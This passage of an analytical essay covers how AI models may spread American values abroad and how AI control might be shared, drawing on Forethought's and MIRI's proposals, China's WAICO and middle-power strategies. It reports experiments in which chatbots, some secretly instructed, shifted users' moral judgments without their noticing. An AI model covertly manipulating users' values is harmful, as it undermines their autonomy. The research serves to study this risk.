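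The model's first suggestions were pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Indians who used the suggestions wrote more like Americans. The average similarity between Indian and American texts, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 when both groups used it. A program trained to tell the two groups' texts apart was right 90.6% of the time when they wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. On the requests for leave, which contained no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

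Some of the details that disappeared were religious. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who had AI help wrote about family gatherings, gifts and happiness. The suggestions also moved Indians towards the Americans' usual style more than they moved Americans towards the Indians' style.

The experiment measured what people wrote in one session, not what they believed. The share of Indian participants who wrote about Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 without AI suggestions to 5 of 36 with them. The share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, but the groups were too small to show that the suggestions caused this.

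*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about public issues using a writing tool that favoured one side, and their own opinions moved towards that side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

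Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot changed people's moral judgments and that the changes were still present two weeks later. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they probably did not notice the attempt.

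The sample was small. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was high and strictness when it was low, so it pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule this out as the explanation.

In both of these studies, the researchers made the AI take a side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Most first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think but not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written text. Those who chatted then gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to duties towards others. The shift was similar for all three models, at 0.31 to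 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. It had almost vanished by the next task, which participants did without AI.

This result matters because nobody had told the models to promote individual success. But all the participants were American, so the study does not show what happens to people from less individualistic cultures.

None of these experiments shows a lasting change in a society. The longest effect on moral judgements lasted two weeks and came from deliberate persuasion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for a month, and their agreement with the AI in conversation rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, but that does not mean they adopted its values. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists drift in users' values as a risk that researchers could observe only over much longer periods.

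Even a long study would have trouble separating the effect of AI from that of television, migration or economic growth. Earlier media also give reason for caution. Daryani and colleagues cite survey research showing that countries' values have moved further apart over the past four decades, although American films, music and websites reached most of the world during that time. AI could have a stronger effect because it answers each person individually, but that is a guess.

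### When governments try to set a model's values

So far this influence has mostly been unplanned. Governments have also tried to decide what models say.

In July 2025, on the same day as the order that created the AI exports programme, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of a partisan ideology, and criticises a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in historical pictures.

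The order applies only to what the US government buys, and it says officials should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately. It could still affect people abroad, because training a frontier model is so expensive that a company may prefer to sell one version to everybody, including federal agencies. But the company could instead give the government a version with different instructions, which costs little and wouldn't affect foreign users. The tests described above did not compare models from before and after the order, so they can't show whether it changed anything abroad.

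Supporters can say that the order removes political bias without adding any. The complaint about the pictures is reasonable, since a user who asks for a medieval pope should get an accurate one. But the order also lists systemic racism and unconscious bias as objectionable ideology, which takes a side in an American dispute. If a company changed its main model to comply, that dispute could influence what a user in South Africa is told about the effects of apartheid, and the next administration might want the opposite answer.

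American politicians have been more ambitious in speeches than in law. Drexel quotes the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wants to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on ensuring that frontier AI protects free speech and American values. Neither gives developers much guidance on how a model should handle questions that divide Americans, such as abortion.

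Appeals to American values can also serve domestic purposes. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. Leach argues that participants used familiar stories about technology and progress to support some kinds of regulation and to portray others as unworkable or even anti-American. In those hearings, appeals to American values were more about how to regulate companies at home than about changing anyone abroad.

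China goes further in law, with rules in effect since August 2023 that require generative AI services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". These officially include patriotism and harmony, but also democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. The rules also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for their models to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled.

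The American order is a condition for selling to one large customer, whereas a Chinese company that breaks China's rules can lose the right to serve the public. China's rules do not cover services offered only abroad, but a company that trains a model to satisfy them may release the same weights worldwide. Drexel warns that cheap models of this kind are already spreading.

The finding by Haslett and colleagues that Chinese models answer like Americans does not show that the Chinese rules have failed, because the questionnaires left out questions about political systems, which were not part of the survey in China. The rules probably have their greatest effect on answers to such questions. A government seems able to make a model avoid certain topics or repeat an official position without changing its general outlook.

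### The lesson of the internet

Drexel argues that a technology keeps its makers' values only if someone works to preserve them. His main example is the internet, which its American designers meant to be open. According to research that Leach cites, politicians, investors and ordinary Americans commonly described it as a force for freedom by the end of the 1990s. China nonetheless used it for censorship and surveillance, and now sells the tools to other governments.

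Drexel wants a national commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. He also wants much stricter limits on American companies that help China's surveillance industry. He thinks more active American diplomacy might have changed how China's internet developed, but he offers little evidence that the Chinese government would have listened.

The comparison with the internet is imperfect. The internet's basic rules move data between computers regardless of content, so a censor can block a website and leave the network running. A language model produces the content itself, and its values affect its answers on thousands of subjects. This makes a model more effective than the internet at spreading values, and makes those values harder to remove completely.

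A government can still control a model much as China controlled the internet, by filtering its answers, adding instructions or, if its weights are open, retraining it. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Chinese censorship had made it avoid, and released the result. Whoever holds a model's weights has final control over what it says, and that includes a police state that holds the weights of an American model.

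### From American models to American values abroad

American models can make another country more American only if their Western lean survives in the products people there use, users absorb it, and the effect lasts and spreads. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

Instructions are the easiest way to reduce a model's lean toward American values. Tao and colleagues found that telling recent GPT models which country to represent brought their answers closer to local values for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, but not for the rest. Instructions worked especially badly for France in Luther and Brown's test, where all eight models were told to answer as French people and ended up closer to the United States than to France.

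Using the local language is not a dependable substitute. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that prompts in a user's native language moved Claude's answers towards the community and Gemini's towards individual independence. The choice of language can also change the advice people get. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models given an account of a depressed friend judged the depression more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the account was in English rather than Chinese.

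Many users can't give the model instructions, so the company that makes the program they use decides which culture the model follows. Agarwal and colleagues point out that someone who accepts suggestions in an email program, for example, can't make that choice.

Local training gives a country more control, especially when it starts from an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. India's Sarvam and Saudi Arabia's Humain are building models for local languages. But a local developer still depends on the available text. Nguyen and Ahmad cite research in which even models trained only on Arabic tended to give Western answers. Singh and Sengupta write that a model's behaviour can also shift after release as developers update it and connect it to foreign services. A government that wants a model to reflect local values therefore has to keep testing it.

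The argument that American models spread American values is much stronger when a country relies on a few closed models. If most of its schools, offices and phones use the same model, that model's small biases push everyone in the same direction. The supplier can also change the model for everyone at once, and a buyer who cannot see the weights may notice that the answers have changed without knowing why. The complete packages the United States is promoting would increase this reliance if buyers accepted the American model along with the chips.

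Even then, spreading values is not necessarily imposing them. A teenager in Jakarta who becomes more individualistic after years of talking to a chatbot may have been persuaded by its view of life, as earlier generations were by foreign novels and films. It would be condescending to assume that foreigners who adopt an American attitude did not choose it. But the experiments suggest that people often fail to notice the influence, which makes it hard to reject.

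The case that American models impose US values abroad would be strongest if the US government got a developer to change a model's answers to promote a particular view, and a foreign country's schools and ministries could not switch to another model without serious harm. No public evidence shows that this has happened. The government has shown that it can set conditions on the models it buys and cut off foreign users, and combining the two would take little new technology.

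## Shared control: a US-led project with partners, and a treaty to halt

Two detailed proposals would make control over AI less one-sided than if Washington decided alone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, has designed a project in which the United States and its partners would build the most powerful systems together. MIRI has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would stop everyone, themselves included, from building superintelligence. Neither proposal would require a country to become a democracy, but both would give most countries very little say over rules they would have to live with.

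### How Forethought's project would work

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an intergovernmental body that would build AGI and later superintelligence. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The body would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project and would need its approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations.

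The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy a stake.

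| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10%, half split equally and half by population | In proportion to equity |
| Later members and companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. It would need two-thirds of the votes for a short list of major decisions:

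- which company builds AGI;
- what limits to place on the values and aims that developers train into it;
- when to deploy a model, release its weights or pass the technology to a private company;
- whom to exclude from membership, and which outside countries are in good standing;
- how to enforce the treaty, and whether to amend it.

Forethought leaves everything else to the American majority because it doubts that the United States would join on weaker terms and because it wants the project to decide quickly.

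On a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The eight other founders have 15 between them, so if all the later members were opposed, the United States would need nearly every founder's votes. But it could also get enough votes from the later members to outvote all eight founders. Forethought's main proposal prevents this by requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree. The draft treaty in its appendix omits that rule.

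The omission matters even more if companies buy the whole 23%. Their shares carry no votes, and the draft does not specify whether to count them in the total. If those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision by itself.

Countries outside the project would have far less influence. If every country in the world were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9% of the project under the formula, although it has more people than all nine founders combined. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. India could buy a larger share, but a poor country probably could not.

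### What the project would ask of outsiders

A country stays in good standing if it trains no model above the limit without permission and makes no cyberattack or other aggressive move against a member. In return, it can buy limited access to the project's models, trade in AI products and collect its small share of the profits. It also gets a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would shut countries that are not in good standing out of all AI-related trade.

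These conditions don't cover elections or courts, so a monarchy could meet them as easily as a republic. Kenya has no frontier developers, so it would give up little at first by promising not to train a giant model. China would have to give up an industry it considers vital or lose a kind of trade that might by then include most goods and services. Once AI did most economically useful work, the penalty for refusing to restrain this one technology would reach the whole economy, and few governments could bear it.

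The project would also make choices about values. The draft says that beneficial AGI should help protect individual rights and suggests that no model should be loyal to a single country or person. Japan and South Korea would have some influence over how the project put these aims into practice, so the decisions would involve a broader group than the staff of one American company. An Indonesian user would still get a model whose limits other countries had chosen.

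Votes would protect the partners only while the United States respected the results. Forethought therefore wants half the computing power to be in other founding countries, and every founder to have a switch that can shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the key, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures resemble the deposit of chips that Patell and Guest suggest. They are the most important part of the design, but also the part the United States is least likely to accept. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes this in a footnote and offers a weaker version, in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

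### Whether it is better than the alternatives

Forethought compares the project with three other ways of developing AGI:

| Alternative | Why a joint project might be better | Why it might be worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | More checks on American power, more legitimacy, more sharing of benefits, possibly a larger lead | Slower and more bureaucratic; secrets are harder to keep |
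| Private companies under regulation | Less racing and better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible, with less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate and less likely to include China |

The shared project's advantage over a US-only one is fairly convincing. An American president who wanted to use AGI to dominate other countries, or Americans, would have to get past eight governments with reasons to object. Its advantage over private companies is less clear, because the project would deliberately create a monopoly. Forethought has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. It also admits that the plan underrepresents most of humanity.

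Forethought favours democracies as founders because it expects them to reflect and compromise more, and because if one democratic leader wanted to become a dictator, the others would be unlikely to share that aim. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why India, Brazil and France would not be founders. The founders are countries that either share American secrets or make something the United States needs. The Dutch, for instance, could threaten to withhold lithography machines, while Brazil could make no comparable threat.

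### Intelsat, the model for the project

Forethought's design draws heavily on Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build the system alone, but chose to have partners because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and more influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

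Governments signed the first agreement in Washington on 20 August 1964. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) includes Britain, Canada, Japan and Spain, then a dictatorship, among the early signatories. The Americans had kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations because they expected them to demand one vote per country. Membership was much more open than the negotiations. UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964) lists Algeria, India, Indonesia and Iraq among the eventual parties.

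The United States began with about 60% of the votes because it made the most international telephone calls. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% combined, which kept the American share above half. An American company, COMSAT, ran the system day to day.

The treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 14 matters on which the United States needed other members' support, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite. The combined vote for a proposal had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points in total, so the United States also needed some European votes. After 60 days without agreement, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions, and Europe alone could no longer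 block them.

Suppose the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan want one technical design and every other member wants another. The table is calculated as if the three partners kept their 8.5 points throughout Intelsat's history and Forethought's eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally.

| Rules | Votes in favour | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat from 1964 | 60 + 8.5 = 68.5% | 72.5%, then 68.5% after 60 days | Blocked at first, then adopted |
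| Intelsat's board from 1973 | 40 + 8.5 = 48.5% | At least a majority | Rejected |
| Forethought, major decision | 52 + 5.6 = 57.6% | 66.7%, and six of the nine founders | Rejected |
| Forethought, ordinary decision | 57.6% | More than 50% | Adopted |

The second row reflects the members' new agreement, Intelsat (1971), which took effect in 1973. The board still ran the business by weighted votes, but the agreement limited the United States to 40% of them, however much it used the satellites, so it could no longer win there alone. The agreement also created an assembly in which each country had one vote and important decisions needed two-thirds of those voting. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

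Even before 1973, partners got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Their companies won contracts roughly in proportion to each country's share, if price and quality were comparable. These were good terms for countries with little bargaining power. European governments had considered a rival system but found that they lacked the technology. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

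### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat because the 1964 agreement obliged members to negotiate a new agreement later. All sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so Europeans could accept poor terms at first and wait to renegotiate. Forethought's proposal includes a similar obligation. Members of the project would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

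Five years could be far too long, because if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the United States might be much stronger when the talks began than when it made the promise, leaving its partners little to bargain with. Forethought recognises that the United States would become less willing to trade away later influence as it grew more dominant. The promise would be more credible if it had to be kept before AGI, while Dutch machines and Japanese materials still mattered.

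Countries could also refuse Intelsat without losing much. They had undersea cables, and in 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival satellite organisation, Intersputnik, whose agreement includes the phrase "respect for the sovereignty and independence of states". Forethought's project would deny trade to prevent any such rival.

Intelsat also shows that sharing control over a technology does not stop one country's culture from spreading through it. American officials wanted satellites to carry American culture to developing countries, and Forethought notes that American media did become very influential there. Intelsat's members voted on satellites and budgets, not on what people watched. Letting partners vote on the limits to an AI model's values would give them more influence over content than Intelsat gave its members.

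### Buying influence instead of voting for it

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that foreigners could gain influence by owning shares in the companies that build AGI. He sees this as an improved version of the present system rather than a new institution. Governments, pension funds and individuals everywhere could invest, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or force foreign shareholders out.

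Bostrom points out that a project owned by the American government would exclude 95.8% of the world's people, even if all Americans shared equally in it. He compares this with open investment using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people hold equal shares and the rest hold none, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of company shares, so open investment would be somewhat more equal than a national project but still extremely unequal.

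Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. Bostrom imagines that ordinary shares might carry one vote each, shares reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common AI framework ten, and founders' shares 1,000. If a company issued 900 ordinary shares, 90 reserved shares and 10 founders' shares, the ordinary shareholders would own 90% of the company but have only 900 of its 11,800 votes, or less than 8%. Bostrom gives the vote numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

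Foreign governments would have other means of influence. They could regulate AI products at home, put diplomatic pressure on Washington, exercise any treaty rights they had, and as a last resort seize data centres on their territory. They could also sue in American courts if the company had a legal duty to serve the public and failed to meet it.

Still, the US government could block a product or restrict its export whatever the shareholders wanted. Foreign shareholders in Anthropic had no vote on the June 2026 order. Bostrom's model would therefore spread the profits of AGI more widely than control over it. He accepts that the United States might restrict exports and that China would probably continue its own programme. The model's main advantage is speed, since investors can buy shares long before governments could agree on a treaty.

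### MIRI's agreement to halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) reject all these ways of building superintelligence. They believe that nobody knows how to control it, so sharing the votes would not make it safe. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

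The agreement sets limits on how much computation a developer may use:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. This is a thousandth of Forethought's limit and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- A new model that needs between 10²² and 10²⁴ requires approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ calculations to train an existing model further.

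To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at the sites would use cameras, power readings and the operators' records to check what the chips were doing. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory. A person with 16 H100s at home could reach 10²² calculations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

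Counting chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model by two-thirds each year. After five years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ (10²⁴ / 3⁵). Someone could then train it on 16 H100s in three days without needing approval.

The agreement therefore also bans research on better AI chips and research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

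### Two countries in charge

An executive council would run the agreement. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, and either could veto a decision. They could choose to add other countries to the council. The council could amend the agreement without the approval of the agreement's other members, which could only make suggestions and attend a conference every three years.

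A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site, but Brazil would have no such power over an American university. Surprise inspections would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites, while Brazil would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The agreement gives the United States and China a veto over almost everything, whereas the Baruch Plan would have denied the great powers a veto over punishment.

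Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because no halt could work without the two leading AI powers. They also think a small council would adapt faster than a large one. But the council might stop working if the two countries quarrelled over Taiwan or trade. The head of the agreement's technical body could make urgent changes to the limits, but these would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved them.

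Unlike a national project, a treaty to halt would require the United States to give up its lead and accept Chinese inspectors in its data centres. MIRI suggests that the two countries work up to it by first promising not to use AI to attack vital infrastructure, then warning each other of large training runs, and later testing inspections together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt.

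### What could happen to a country that refused

Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them. Members could add sanctions and visa bans. If these failed and there was credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The agreement treats unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose.

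Under the draft, such attacks must be a last resort, proportionate and aimed at AI facilities, and they must stop when the threat ends. The draft expressly forbids using them to change a government, take territory or seize resources. The attacker must explain its action publicly, and the council reviews it afterwards. But the council can act only if all its members agree, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

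The agreement would still constrain a country that left it. The country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked if it resumed AI development.

Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is comparable to one. Scher and colleagues answer in the draft that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for anyone to wait. A treaty also normally binds only the states that accept it, so members could promise not to retaliate against each other for such strikes, but they could not make that promise for a non-member they bombed.

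### Whether a halt would impose values

The agreement would not make any country adopt American political values, and China's equal place on the council makes that even less likely. The ban on regime change also goes further than Patell and Guest's narrow promise of restraint.

The treaty would still require serious changes to domestic institutions. A democracy would have to punish some scientific research and publication, which conflicts with academic freedom and might conflict with the American constitution. An autocracy would have to protect citizens who reported its secret projects to foreigners, and other members would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues propose these changes to make the halt enforceable, not to spread a way of life. But the changes would be imposed on a country that joined only to avoid sanctions or air strikes.

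The new powers could also outlast their purpose. A government that tracks chips and questions researchers could use the same methods against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a successful private project could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and someone can control it, but it is less persuasive to a country that thinks the danger is remote.

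Some countries that had no part in writing the agreement might still sign it. A government with no hope of building superintelligence would gain protection from those that could, and it would keep the AI it already uses. India would give up more, because it has its own national AI programme and could not catch up while the halt lasted. It might sign if it came to share MIRI's fears, but signing because of sanctions would not show that it did.

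If superintelligence built in one country could kill people everywhere, building it would also impose a risk on other countries without their consent. People in Kenya, for example, have not agreed to a risk created by American or Indian developers. This gives other countries a real claim to stop such a project, much as a town can stop a neighbour from storing explosives. It does not explain why only Washington and Beijing should decide which projects are dangerous enough to stop. Adding elected members to the council, and giving accused countries a hearing before judges from neither power, would make the claim easier to accept, but would also slow down a system that its designers want to act within days.

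## How China and the middle powers have responded

Nobody has yet set up a shared AI project or agreed to a halt, so other countries have had to deal with American control as it stands. China has founded an international organisation for AI, and its companies give away the weights of many of their best models. The middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI, have mostly bought from both while building some capacity of their own. By the end of 2026 most governments could refuse American terms with tolerable drawbacks for everyday AI, but not for the most capable models or the chips needed to train competitors to them.

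### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The proposal did not win formal approval at that summer's AI conference in Shanghai, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. In May 2026, Basu (2026) wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that developing countries had not backed it. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

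The signatories of the treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). India's World notes that the original group included no Western country or close Western ally.

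The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. When China first presented the plan, a Chinese official said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*).

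The ministry's announcement includes no voting rules, no budget and no power to inspect or punish members. If each member has one vote, Laos will have as much voting power as China, but if votes follow financial contributions, China could dominate WAICO much as the United States initially dominated Intelsat. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (August 2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová wrote that little was known about how WAICO would function or who would pay for it.

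On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, and WAICO was not yet fully operational (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

President Xi Jinping has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry but would not give a country an AI industry. Blablová thinks WAICO so far consists mostly of things China was already doing with individual countries.

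### Sovereignty and equal access

Xi said WAICO answered the call of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). He said AI should be a symphony of many countries, not one country's "solo performance". Chinese diplomats also say each state should choose its own AI technologies. Kratsios, the American president's adviser, says much the same when he promotes American AI.

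China's version of sovereignty also covers what a government lets its citizens read. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that this sovereignty in practice means deferring to state control of information and exempting digital policy from human rights law. He expects WAICO to spread both practices by training officials and setting technical standards, so that other countries may gradually accept them as normal. Ikenberry and Kupchan described American influence after 1945 in similar terms.

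American critics also object on commercial grounds. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Chinese technical rules carry the Communist Party's political preferences. They cite a safety test from a Chinese government think tank that scores models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. If other countries adopted such standards, Chinese companies could export more easily and American ones would face extra costs. Wong and Fedasiuk therefore want the United States to join international negotiations on AI instead of treating them all as a threat to its sovereignty.

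These critics are probably right about what China wants, but there is little evidence yet that WAICO will achieve it. Basu notes that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet rules did not persuade developing countries to fully accept state control, and that many of them also value human rights safeguards. Developing countries still have a good reason to join. Asia Times argues that countries used to following other people's rules should not dismiss an invitation to help write some, even one that serves Beijing's interests.

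### What comes with Chinese supply

Chinese AI carries risks of its own. Basu writes that Huawei holds critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage over them. Basu also mentions allegations that Chinese equipment contains back doors for spying. China has also used trade as a political weapon. In 2021 it blocked imports from Lithuania after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name.

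Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use it. A ministry that has downloaded the weights could train the censorship out, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, but a customer of an online service could not. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents. She also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, so a buyer may have to add its own safeguards.

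Brazil shows how a government can try to limit the risk. In 2026 its science ministry and federal data-processing service signed an agreement with the Chinese company iFlytek to develop AI for government use. The minister says the agreement will transfer knowledge to Brazil, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026). If it does, Brazilian engineers may be able to run the systems without iFlytek. But the United States blacklisted iFlytek in 2019 for allegedly helping to surveil Uyghurs, and Brazilians may reasonably ask what data the company will see.

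Chinese supply therefore replaces one dependence with another. It still helps a buyer bargain, because Washington and Beijing rarely want the same concessions.

### What middle powers can do

No middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but several together could keep meaningful control over their own technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). They could pool computing power, share models, buy from both the US and China, or use the parts of the supply chain they hold as bargaining leverage.

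The European Union has the largest plan for pooling computing power. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Together they would hold up to about 500,000 chips for a bloc of about 450 million people, while the United States has authorised up to 300,000 for Qatar alone. The plan would make European developers less dependent on American cloud companies, but most of the chips would still be American-designed. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, negotiated under the threat of higher tariffs, the EU said it intended to spend at least $40 billion on American AI chips and to work towards security requirements in line with American ones.

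Several governments could pay for one large open-weight model and each adapt it to its own languages and laws, which would be cheaper than each building its own. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes governments from Kenya to Brazil that want AI mainly for practical purposes such as better public services. A shared model a year behind the frontier might serve them well. It would help much less with cyber defence, because an attacker may have the newest model.

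Buying from both sides is already common, though it offers little protection from American rules. Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO, and both are among the five countries whose buyers now need an American licence for advanced chips. No public evidence links the licence requirement to WAICO. India leans towards the United States and signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. It also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that China and Russia lead, but its leader is not among those named in the group's declaration on AI (Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*).

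A few middle powers could try to bargain with things the United States needs. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, South Korea makes most of the high-speed memory in AI chips, and Japan supplies essential chemicals. But these industries also need American parts and customers. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so a Dutch embargo would risk ruinous US retaliation.

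China has shown that this kind of bargaining can work. In October 2025 it tightened its controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend, for one year, a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. But China dominates rare earth processing and can survive a trade war. The Netherlands, which relies on American troops for its defence, is in a much weaker position.

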